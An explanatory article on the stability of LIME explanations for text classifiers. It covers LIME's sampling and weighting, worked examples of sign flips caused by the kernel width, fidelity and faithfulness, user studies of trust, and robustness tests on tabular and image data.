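# The Stability of LIME Explanations for Text Classifiers

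## How does LIME explain a text classifier, and what does stability mean?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning classifiers. A text classifier assigns a text a probability for each of several categories, such as positive and negative for a film review, or spam and not spam for an email. Many of the best classifiers are neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, and no one can tell from those parameters why a particular review was classified as negative. For each prediction, LIME lists a few words from the text, each with an estimate of how much it raised or lowered the probability.

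Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Ribeiro published a free Python package for it called lime. They wanted a tool that would work on any classifier, so LIME uses only the outputs of the target classifier (the one whose prediction a user wants to understand). It submits altered copies of the text and records the probabilities that the classifier returns. "Local", the L in LIME, means that the explanation covers one text and texts close to it, not the classifier as a whole.

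The list of words can change when a user would expect it to stay the same. Two runs of LIME on the same review may give different lists. The list may also change when someone adjusts one of LIME's settings or replaces a word with a synonym that does not change the prediction. Researchers use the term "stability" when discussing all of these cases, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

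LIME is still widely used after ten years. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, analyse it as one of two widely used methods for explaining single predictions. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, call LIME and SHAP, a related method that borrows a formula from game theory, the two most widely adopted techniques of their kind. They apply both to classifiers of hate speech and offensive language in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. The LIME package had 11,879 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in May 2025, according to *Lime*, an automatic profile of the project by Ecosyste.ms. This is weak evidence of its use on text, because stars measure interest and the package also handles images and tables.

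### From a text to a ranked list of words

LIME describes a text by which words are present or absent, even if the target classifier represents the text internally as long vectors of numbers that a human reader cannot interpret. If a text has d distinct words, LIME represents each version of it as a row of d ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that is missing, so the intact text is a row of ones.

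Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what the package does next at its default settings. LIME first draws a whole number s between 1 and d, the number of distinct words in the review, with every value equally likely. It then picks s distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each, so if "good" is picked and occurs ten times, all ten are deleted. The remaining text is one sample, and LIME repeats the procedure until it has n samples.

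Because every value of s is equally likely, the average sample lacks about half of the words. For a text with 30 distinct words, only one sample in thirty is missing just one of them. Most of the "local" samples are therefore fragments that a reader would hardly consider versions of the original text.

LIME submits every sample to the target classifier and records the probability of the category being explained. If there are several categories, it explains each one separately. This step takes the most computation because it calls the classifier n times. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 samples and a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, but a large neural network takes longer.

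Next, LIME gives each sample a weight, so that versions close to the original count for more. It measures closeness by the cosine distance between the sample's row of ones and zeros and the row of ones for the intact text. That distance depends only on the share of words that are missing, s/d, and the weight comes out as

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν² )

where ν is the kernel width, the setting that decides how quickly a sample loses weight as it departs from the original. At the default width of ν = 0.25, a sample that lacks a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98. A sample that lacks half has 0.50, and one that lacks nine-tenths has 0.02.

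LIME then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the target classifier on these samples. The surrogate predicts the probability as a constant β₀ plus a weight βⱼ for each word j that is present. Write yᵢ for the target classifier's output on sample i, πᵢ for the weight of that sample, and zᵢⱼ for the 1 or 0 that marks whether word j is in it. LIME picks the values of β that make the following sum as small as possible:

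Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first part sums the surrogate's squared errors, giving more weight to close samples. The second part penalizes large word weights, as in ridge regression, with a default of λ = 1. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the error term grows with the number of samples while the penalty grows only with the number of words, so the penalty has little effect with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.

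LIME then shortens the list of words. In their general statement of the method, Ribeiro and colleagues add a second penalty that rules out any surrogate with more than K words, and they approximate the solution with a selection technique called the lasso. By default, the current package instead fits a surrogate to all the words with a very light penalty, keeps the ten with the largest weights, and fits again on those ten, according to a copy of its source code on uithub. If a user asks for six words or fewer, the package builds the list one word at a time, adding at each step the word that most improves the fit. Asking for six words instead of ten therefore changes the selection procedure as well as the length, and few users can be aware of this.

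The explanation is a list of the surviving words, which the package ranks by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign. A tutorial in the same repository uses the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. The classifier gives one post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and LIME attributes 0.14 of this to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both left over from the message header. Deleting the two words should then lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and Ribeiro reports that the classifier's output after the deletion is close to that.

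The documentation of the LIME package gives these defaults for text:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples (n) | 5,000 | How many altered copies go to the target classifier |
| Kernel width | 25, on a scale where distances run to 100 (so ν = 0.25) | How quickly distant samples lose weight |
| Length of the explanation | 10 words | How many words survive the selection |
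| Repeated words | One unit | Whether LIME deletes all occurrences together |
| Surrogate model | Ridge regression | The form of the imitation |
| Random seed | None | Whether a second run draws the same samples |

Not all implementations of LIME use these values. When the package's option for repeated words is off, LIME treats each position in the text separately and replaces a removed word with a dummy word instead of closing the gap. The documentation reserves this setting for classifiers that use word order. Nearly all modern neural classifiers do, but the option is on by default. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a module of another explanation toolkit that runs the same package, turns it off by default. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a third variant, in which LIME picks whole words as usual but replaces them with a token for "unknown". Two studies can therefore both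 report results for "LIME on text" after giving their classifiers quite different strings.

### A two-word example

Take a sentiment classifier and the text "not good". Keeping or removing each word gives only four versions of the text, so random sampling is unnecessary. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities of "positive": 0.1 for "not good", 0.9 for "good", 0.3 for "not", and 0.5 for the empty text.

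If we fit the surrogate to all four with equal weights and no penalty, the weight of "not" is the average output with the word present minus the average with it absent: (0.1 + 0.3)/2 − (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = −0.5. The same calculation for "good" gives (0.1 + 0.9)/2 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = +0.1. In this explanation, "not" makes the text more negative and "good" makes it slightly more positive, as most people would expect.

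If we drop the empty text because it is too far from the original to count as local, we fit the surrogate only to the original and its two single deletions. These three probabilities determine the three unknowns, so the surrogate matches them exactly. Deleting "not" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives "not" a weight of −0.8. Deleting "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.3, which gives "good" a weight of −0.2. The weight of "good" has changed from positive to negative, though the text and the classifier are the same.

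The kernel width moves the result smoothly from one answer to the other. The next table applies LIME's weighting formula to the four versions, counting each of them once:

| Kernel width | Weight of each single deletion | Weight of the empty text | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (default) | 0.50 | 0.0003 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.14 | −0.68 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.61 | −0.54 | +0.06 |
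| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.10 |

The sign of "good" flips at a width of about 66. (A real run on so short a text would give other numbers, because LIME includes the intact text only once and would draw the empty text about half the time. Counting each version once keeps the arithmetic in view.)

Neither answer is a mistake, because the effect of "good" in this classifier depends on the words around it. It adds 0.4 to the probability on its own and subtracts 0.2 after "not". A surrogate that assigns one fixed number to each word can't represent both effects, so it reports a mixture of them, in proportions set by the kernel width. A narrow kernel gives the effect of "good" in this exact phrase, while a wide one averages over phrases that the user didn't ask about.

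### Three kinds of stability

Unlike the example, most LIME explanations depend on random sampling. A text with 30 distinct words has 2³⁰ versions, more than a billion, and LIME queries the classifier on 5,000 of them. A second run draws a different 5,000 and fits a slightly different surrogate. Repeat-run variation is the change in the explanation when the text, classifier and settings stay the same and LIME only draws new samples. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, call it inherent instability. Fixing the random seed suppresses this variation only by making every run repeat the same arbitrary draw.

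Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights its samples by closeness, but they gave no measurements. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that as the number of samples grows, the word weights settle around fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. Their guarantee is very loose. The number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e raised to 10/ν², where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, the second factor is e¹⁶⁰. The theorem therefore shows that variation between repeat runs vanishes in the limit, but how much remains at 5,000 samples has to be measured. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, with a linear classifier and a text of 29 distinct words, the results of 100 default runs were close to the predicted values. Because it proves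 that the weights settle down, their analysis is a result about repeat runs, although Burger and colleagues describe it as being about something other than stability.

Stability across settings means that the explanation stays much the same when the user changes n, the kernel width or the length of the list. Taking more samples does not remove the effect of the kernel width, because the values that the weights settle around depend on it. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same reversal as in the invented "not good" example in a real document, where LIME's weight for the word "came" was negative near ν = 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width of 0.25 is not far from the crossing. They know of no principled way to choose the width. Amoukou and Brunel, writing about LIME in general, also count this choice among its weaknesses, particularly when there are many features.

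Burger and colleagues define inherent instability as change in the explanation when neither the text nor the classifier changes. They measure it by comparing explanations at different values of n, which they call the sampling rate, so their comparison mixes the effect of drawing new samples with the effect of changing n.

The remaining kind of stability concerns near-identical texts. Burger and colleagues state the general requirement that similar inputs should produce similar explanations. For text, the useful version is stability under rewording, meaning how little the explanation changes when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning or the classifier's prediction. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was good" and "The movie was good" the same probability of being positive. If LIME ranks "good" first for the first sentence but "was" first for the second, the explanation is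 not stable under that rewording.

A test like this also picks up random variation from sampling. LIME must draw fresh samples for the second text, so some of the difference between the two lists would have appeared even if LIME had been run again on the first text. Burger and colleagues therefore measure this inherent instability before they reword anything, as a baseline. The classifier may also treat "film" and "movie" differently while arriving at the same probability, in which case a change in the explanation would be correct.

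### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation can be stable and still be bad. A program that listed a text's words in alphabetical order would give the same list on every run, but the list would not explain the classifier's prediction. Two other properties also affect how good an explanation is, and researchers do not consistently distinguish their names. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" for the same thing.

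Fidelity here means how closely the surrogate model reproduces the target classifier's outputs near the text. In the "not good" example, the surrogate with equal weights predicts 0.25 for "not good", where the classifier gives 0.1, and it is also off by 0.15 on each of the other three versions. Repeating the calculation gives the same word weights, so repeat-run stability is perfect, but fidelity is only moderate. The package reports fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate captures, which is about 0.74 in this case. The surrogate fitted to three versions has an R² of 1 on those three, but it assigns the empty text a probability of 1.1.

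Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the target classifier used. It can be poor even when fidelity is perfect. For example, a classifier might rate reviews as helpful purely by their length. If no word in a review occurs twice, deleting any word lowers the score by the same amount, so a surrogate that gives every word equal weight matches the classifier exactly. The explanation then lists individual words as contributing to the score, although the classifier used only the number of words.

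A user can roughly check an explanation by deleting the highlighted words and rerunning the classifier. The tutorial *black box text classifiers*, for ELI5, another Python library that follows the LIME algorithm, does this with a post about kidney stones. It first notes that the explanation describes the surrogate, which learned from the classifier's outputs, not the true labels. After the deletion, the probability of the medical category falls to 0.376, behind Christianity at 0.414. This is decent evidence that the words mattered as a group, but it doesn't show whether they are listed in the right order.

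Better evidence comes from classifiers whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions that could use at most ten words for any one review, then checked how many of those words LIME recovered. It recovered more than 90% of them on both book and DVD reviews. Mardaoui and Garreau reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They showed that, for a linear classifier, LIME's weight for a word is roughly 1.36 times the classifier's own coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value, a standard score that is high for words frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. For simple decision trees, they showed that LIME gives large weights to the words the tree relies on and weights near zero to the rest.

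Amoukou and Brunel study a harder case than these, a classifier that switches between two rules depending on one feature of the input, and find that LIME has trouble identifying the features that matter for a given input. Their features are numbers, but a similar example can be built with words. Suppose a spam filter flags emails containing "invoice" only if they also contain "overdue", and flags all other emails only if they contain "prize". For an email with all three words, the first rule applies and "prize" plays no part in the decision. But many of the altered copies lack "invoice", and for those copies "prize" alone determines the result. With equal weights on all eight versions, the surrogate gives "overdue" and "prize" 0.5 each and "invoice" 0. The calculation involves no random sampling, so the error is the same every time. When fitted only to the email and its three single deletions,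 the surrogate gives "overdue" a weight of 1 and "prize" a weight of 0. The kernel width therefore determines whether this explanation is faithful, just as it determined the sign of the weight for "good" in the earlier example.

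## Why does stability matter for trusting an explanation?

In the spam-filter example, LIME gives the same explanation every time, so running it again would not expose the error. Researchers still treat stability as a condition for trusting an explanation. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, calls it a "necessary attribute", and Burger and colleagues argued two years earlier that if a method is unstable, all its explanations are suspect.

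### From consistency to trust

Nobody can tell from a large neural network's parameters why it made a prediction, so nobody has a correct explanation to compare with LIME's list of words. Ribeiro and colleagues could count how many of the right words LIME recovered only because they had built classifiers simple enough to read. Burger concludes that, without a correct explanation to compare against, we should judge an explainer by how consistent its explanations are when the input changes but its meaning does not.

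Judging explanations by eye does not seem to work. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, participants rated how faithful explanations were, and their ratings had almost no correlation with measured faithfulness (r below 0.03 throughout). A GPT model wrote the explanations in fluent prose, which may have made the bad ones more convincing than a bare list of words would be. Users of LIME can still easily check an explanation by looking at R², deleting the highlighted words, or running LIME again.

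Suppose one run ranks "boring" as the word that did most to make a review negative, and the next run ranks "ending" first. At most one of them is right about the top word, and a user who saw only one run can't tell whether it was right.

How often repeated LIME runs agree sets an upper limit on how often they can be right. Suppose exactly one word contributed most to the prediction, and LIME ranks it first with probability p on any run. Two independent runs both rank it first with probability p², so the probability A that they have the same top word is at least p², which means p is at most √A. For example, if pairs of runs have the same top word only 49% of the time, LIME finds the right one at most 70% of the time. Agreement sets no lower limit on p, because every run could give the same wrong word.

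### What a misleading explanation costs

Developers use LIME to find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong words. A developer who saw "Host" and "NNTP" in the newsgroup example would strip the headers and retrain. But if LIME happened to rank those words low, the fault would stay, and a harmless word ranked high by chance might lead the developer to remove something useful. Burger and colleagues point out that methods like LIME are a core component of some debugging tools and some systems in which people correct a model by hand.

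A developer who compares one explanation from before retraining with one from after could also easily mistake sampling noise for an improvement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how LIME's explanations change when one numeric feature in a table is replaced by a few broad bins. For lists of five or more features, rerunning LIME changed the ranking more than the binning did. The study used one dataset and one family of models, and the comparison was slightly uneven because the binning test held the random seed fixed while the rerun test varied it.

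Burger and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts a disease from a patient's own description. The patient reports joint pain and a rash that gets worse in winter, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. LIME ranks "joint" third. When they replace "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently", the prediction stays the same but "joint" falls to eleventh, too low to appear in a list of LIME's default length. Neither a rash nor joint pain is a typical symptom of a peptic ulcer, so a doctor who saw the first list might have good reason to question the prediction. The second list omits one of the main reasons for doubt. Burger and colleagues searched for replacements that would have this effect, so the example doesn't show how often it happens by chance.

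Content moderation is another setting where people make decisions with a classifier's help. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out For Updates*, list toxic content detection beside medical diagnosis and investment. Suppose a classifier flags a post as hateful, and a moderator looks at LIME's list of words before deciding whether to remove it. If an insult tops the list, the moderator will probably remove the post. If the name of a religious group tops it, the moderator may suspect that the classifier reacts to any mention of the group, and leave the post up. A different random draw in LIME could change which word comes first, and so whether the post is removed.

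In moderation, some people also have a motive to exploit instability under rewording. An author who can't get a post past the classifier could look for a wording whose explanation makes the flag look like a mistake to the human reviewer. This scenario is hypothetical, but Burger and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use LIME's instability to force unfaithful explanations.

### Objections and replies

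An explainer that lists a text's words in alphabetical order would pass every rerun test, whatever the classifier does, so stability is not sufficient for trust. This is consistent with Burger's position, which is only that stability is necessary. But it is a reason not to choose between explainers by stability alone. An explainer can become more stable by responding less to the classifier, so the most stable one available might be close to the alphabetical list.

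Whether stability is necessary depends on what has changed between the two explanations. The earlier spam filter counts "overdue" if an email contains "invoice", and "prize" if it doesn't. If the sender of an email with all three words replaces "invoice" with "bill", the filter still flags the email, but now because of "prize" instead of "overdue". A faithful explanation therefore has to change, even though the email's meaning and the prediction stay the same.

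Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) take a stricter view in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*. They argue that small errors are common in business data, and that if one moves the top reason for a prediction from "monthly charges" to "contract type", the explanation lacks credibility even if the prediction stays the same. This seems too quick, because in the spam example the explanation is accurate and the filter behaves erratically. A user is right to be wary either way, since a reason that disappears when someone writes "bill" is a poor basis for a decision. But the remedy in the spam example would be a better filter, and a more stable explainer would only conceal the problem. Telling whether the explainer or the classifier is at fault takes evidence about how the classifier reaches its predictions, which LIME's lists alone can't provide.

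Another objection is that two different explanations need not conflict. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", and either word would have been enough to make it negative. Then a list headed by "dull" and a list headed by "boring" are each partly right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on explaining the internal workings of neural networks, describes explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that several explanations can coexist because they serve different goals or simplify the world in different ways.

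LIME run at two kernel widths fits that description well, because a narrow kernel and a wide one simplify the classifier in different ways. Comparisons between LIME and other methods fit it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these methods often compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed".

Neither objection justifies different explanations for an identical text. The classifier gives the same text the same probability, so the reasons for its prediction can't have changed, and both runs of LIME have the same goal and simplify in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore counts different orderings across runs of one method as real instability. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also distinguishes differences between methods from differences between runs of one method, though its reruns can include retraining the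 model.

If more than one explanation can be correct, some changes in word ranking are harmless. When "dull" and "boring" matter about equally, a small sampling error will reverse their order, but neither order is very misleading. The √A limit doesn't apply to such cases because it assumes a single correct answer. But LIME reports each weight without showing how much it would change on another run, so a user who sees "dull" ranked slightly above "boring" can't tell whether the difference is real.

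### How people handle conflicting explanations

Most of the evidence about how people use explanations concerns disagreement between methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They usually looked at the top five to ten features. The set of top features was the most critical information for 21 of them, while 19 cared whether a feature counted for or against the prediction and 18 paid close attention to the order. All but one thought raw importance values could not be compared across methods. If LIME's users read its lists in the same way, changes in the top features matter far more than small changes in the weights.

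Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods, including LIME, on a neural network that sorts news text by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. Some of this disagreement may be LIME's own noise. They used 500 samples per explanation, a tenth of the package's default, after a check suggested that more would make little difference. Burger and colleagues argue that using so few greatly exaggerates LIME's instability.

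For a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues recruited 13 people from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts whether a criminal defendant will get a high or low risk score. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of disagreements and a method called Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and 32% concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, but neither is good evidence about what the network used.

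The same study asked participants about their own work, where 14 had encountered disagreements between explanations. Seven of them had personal rules for choosing a method, five described no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, but this percentage represents only 12 people.

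Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that people fall back on what they already believe. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), ten participants chose the explanation they trusted most from LIME, SHAP and a third option, the "confounder". For one course, eight chose SHAP. For another, four chose the confounder and three each chose LIME and SHAP. Only two people chose the same method both times, possibly because the others picked whichever explanation confirmed their prior view of the course. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people given a dashboard of several explanations often anchored on one, and some disregarded any that conflicted with an interpretation they had already formed. If LIME's users behave similarly, they will tend to keep whichever list seems most plausible to them, and instability gives them more lists to choose from.

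### Does instability reduce trust?

A search found no user studies of LIME's stability on text. The closest study, *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust* by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, used tables of student data. Its 30 participants saw a student's predicted grade with a LIME explanation, then saw the explanation update after each of two minor changes to the student's details. Wang and colleagues adjusted the explanations by hand so that the feature weights moved only slightly in the stable condition and fluctuated a great deal in the unstable one. Participants then predicted the grade themselves and rated their trust on a five-point scale.

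Participants' stated trust did not differ significantly between the stable and unstable explanations, but they made a larger share of appropriate decisions with the stable ones (t = 3.842, p < 0.001). Wang and colleagues count this share as a behavioural measure of trust. The difference could just as well be because stable explanations are easier to use, or because the stable ones in this study were more accurate, since they began as high-fidelity explanations and the unstable ones had large artificial errors in their weights.

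Wang and Yin found almost the reverse when a model update changed the explanations. The changes did not affect how readily people adopted the AI's recommendations, but they could affect stated trust and satisfaction. Trust also seems to depend on how accurate the classifier is. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, found that a low-fidelity explanation reduced trust in a classifier with 76% accuracy, while a high-fidelity one had no significant effect. For a classifier that was nearly always wrong, neither made a difference. It's hard to predict from these results how someone would react to two conflicting LIME explanations of one text.

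Inconsistency can be useful when people can see it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment on answers from large language models and found that inconsistent explanations made people rely less on incorrect answers. A person who runs LIME once gets no such warning, because they don't see the other lists it might have produced. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool, shows LIME beside two versions of SHAP and presents disagreement as a reason to rely less on any one of them. A developer could build a similar display from repeated runs of LIME on one text, which would let users see the variation before they act on a single list.

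## How has stability been tested on tabular and image data?

Researchers first studied the stability of explanations on tables and images. LIME follows the same steps on these data as on text, but with different features from the words it uses in text. In a table, each feature is a column, such as a loan applicant's income, and LIME makes samples by drawing new values for the columns. In an image, the features are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME makes samples by painting over a random selection of them.

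*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists the input, the model and the settings as three things a tester can vary. Measuring variation between repeat runs requires another test, in which the tester keeps all three the same.

### The continuity test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, start from the idea that a slight change to an input should change the explanation only slightly, as long as the prediction barely moves. They turn this into a number by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Write x for the input, x′ for a nearby input, and E(x) for the list of feature weights that the explainer gives for x. Their estimate is the largest ratio within a small distance ε of x:

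L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within ε of x

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. People often call L a local Lipschitz estimate, because a function is Lipschitz continuous if a ratio like this never exceeds some fixed limit. If L is large, the explanation changes sharply somewhere near x.

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME explains the score of an applicant at (0.50, 0.30) with a weight of 0.60 for income and 0.20 for debt. For a neighbour at (0.53, 0.34), it gives 0.30 for income and 0.60 for debt. The two applicants are √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 apart, and their explanations are √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50 apart, so the ratio is 10. Another neighbour, at (0.56, 0.38), gets weights of 0.54 and 0.28. Its inputs and explanation are both 0.10 away from the first applicant's, so the ratio is 1. If the applicant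 had no other neighbours, L would be 10, the larger of the two ratios.

An input has infinitely many neighbours, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an automatic search to find the worst one. They let each feature move by up to 0.1 and allowed the search 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Categories can't move by 0.1, so for tables with categorical columns they compared each person with similar people in the test data.

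Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested explanations of a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They found LIME less stable than gradient-based methods, which use the network's internals to calculate how fast its output changes as each pixel changes. When they added random noise to a digit, the network's probability hardly changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and LIME's varied dramatically in some cases. They also searched near each of 100 digits for the small change that most altered the explanation. Every method was affected, LIME most of all. They attribute this to LIME's superpixels, which are so coarse that a small change in the image can switch a whole patch on or off in the explanation.

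*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* compared LIME only with SHAP on tabular data, because the gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. The result depended on the data. The paper's figure captions give the ratio for the worst pair in two examples. For Boston house prices, it was 18.17 with LIME and 6.98 with SHAP, but for a dataset of criminal defendants, 0.67 with LIME and 3.63 with SHAP. These are single pairs, and the model of the defendants was a simple logistic regression, so these ratios don't show which method is more stable in general.

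Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that no particular value of L is the right one, and they use it only to compare methods. Even comparison is awkward, because a method that doubled all its weights would double its L while ranking the features in the same order.

A more serious problem for LIME is that L, like any test on altered inputs, includes variation between repeated runs, and dividing by the distance between inputs magnifies that variation for close neighbours. Suppose that rerunning LIME on the same applicant shifts the weights by a distance of 0.05. That shift alone gives a ratio of 1 for a neighbour 0.05 away, 5 for one 0.01 away and 50 for one 0.001 away, even if the model behaves the same way for both applicants. A search for the largest ratio will also tend to select cases where random sampling happened to shift the weights most. Gradient methods like those in the digit test involve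 no random sampling, so part of the gap between them and LIME may be sampling noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not measure that part by running LIME repeatedly on unchanged inputs.

A low L doesn't mean that an explanation is right, either. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) applied LIME, SHAP and a method called LPI to logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough that the correct explanations are known. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three, but its explanations were the closest to the correct ones.

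### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for image changes that people can't see and that alter a prediction's explanation without changing the prediction. They took 512 photographs that a neural network had classified correctly. For each one, they used three methods that rely on the network's internals to compute saliency maps, which score every pixel by its importance to the prediction. They then adjusted the pixels in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that would change the map most, and kept only the altered images that the network still gave the original label.

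The maps changed drastically while the network's confidence stayed about the same. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the most important region had moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, but it was still vulnerable.

Random noise also changed which pixels the maps marked as important. After a random change of 8 units to every pixel (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), the old and new maps shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels on average. But this measure is strict, because it counts a complete miss even if the importance only moves to the next pixel, which a person looking at the map would hardly notice. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The deliberate changes are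 much better evidence that the explanations are fragile, because they did substantially change that shape.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not test LIME, but their experiment shows that explanations can be unstable even without random sampling, which none of their three methods use. They argue that the maps were correct both before and after the change, and that the network had become sensitive to different pixels. This can't happen in a linear model, where each feature has the same effect everywhere, but a neural network's response is curved, so small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in its slope. Explanations of smaller images were more robust in their tests, which fits this account. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* later gave formal guarantees linking the stability of several explainers, including SHAP, to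 the smoothness of the model.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't depends on what the explanation is for. A developer debugging a model needs to know about everything that affected the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to understand the subject the model describes needs the features the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model. LIME has both kinds of user, and a single stability score can't serve them equally well.

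All of these experiments assume an honest developer, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest one can build a model whose LIME explanations are misleading.

### Repeated runs on a table

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) directly tested how much LIME's explanations vary between repeated runs, using credit data from several Italian financial institutions. Lenders may have to explain their credit decisions to applicants or regulators.

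They propose two scores from 0 to 100, one for how consistently LIME selects the same features and one for how consistently it weights them. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the share of features that two runs have in common, averaged over every pair of runs. Suppose three runs select income, debt and age; income, debt and job; and income, debt and age again. The pairs share two, three and two of their three features, so the VSI is the average of 2/3, 1 and 2/3, or about 78 out of 100. The VSI ignores the order of the features, so LIME could still score 100 if the top feature changed on every run.

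The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how well the weights agree across runs. For each run, Visani and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval around each feature's weight, a range meant to allow for sampling error. They count two runs as agreeing on a feature if their intervals overlap. For example, if three runs put the weight of income at 0.25 to 0.35, 0.28 to 0.38 and 0.37 to 0.47, two of the three pairs overlap, so income scores 67. The CSI is the average score over all the features.

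This is a lenient test. When two estimates are equally precise, their 95% intervals separate only if the estimates differ by more than 3.9 standard errors, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level needs a difference of 2.8. Noisier runs also have wider intervals, which overlap more easily. A low CSI is therefore strong evidence of instability, but a high one may only mean that the runs were imprecise.

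Visani and colleagues trained a model on 20 features of about 39,000 loan applicants and had LIME list the seven most important features for an applicant whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer. They ran LIME ten times at each of two settings. At the first setting, the explanations were consistent, and the main reasons were a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments. At the second, which used a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, each run produced a different formula. Running LIME ten times and calculating both indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so a lender could easily check every explanation. The comparison covers only one applicant and shows that bad settings can cause instability, but not how often they do.

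LIME also gave nearly all features similar, small weights when the model was trained on 100 features instead of 20. The proposed explanation is that with many features, the nearest sample is almost as far away as the farthest, so the kernel can't separate local samples from distant ones.

Visani and colleagues say their indices would also work on text and images, as long as LIME's surrogate is a ridge regression. They add that a high score does not guarantee fidelity.

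### When an important feature vanishes

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived mathematically what LIME's explanations converge to on tabular data. By default, LIME first divides each column's values into four bins with equal numbers of rows. For each column, its surrogate uses only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the row being explained. A typical explanation therefore gives a single weight to a range, such as an income "between 30,000 and 45,000".

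Garreau and von Luxburg began with a linear model because its coefficients give the correct explanation. They proved that LIME's weight for each feature is, on average, proportional to the model's coefficient for it. They also found that the factor connecting the two can be zero at certain settings, which makes a feature that the model relies on disappear from the explanation.

By their formula, LIME's weight for income in a linear model is the model's coefficient times the difference between the average income of the samples inside the applicant's bin and the average income of those outside it. If the weighted samples happen to centre on the middle of the bin, those outside it balance above and below, so the two averages are equal and LIME's weight for income is zero.

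If incomes follow a bell curve, an applicant whose income is half a standard deviation above average falls in the bin that runs from the average to 0.67 standard deviations above it. The middle of that bin is 0.34 standard deviations above average. In Garreau and von Luxburg's setup, the weighted samples centre on 0.5/(1 + ν²), where ν is the kernel width in standard deviations. This equals 0.34 when ν is about 0.70, and LIME then gives income no weight, however much the model depends on it.

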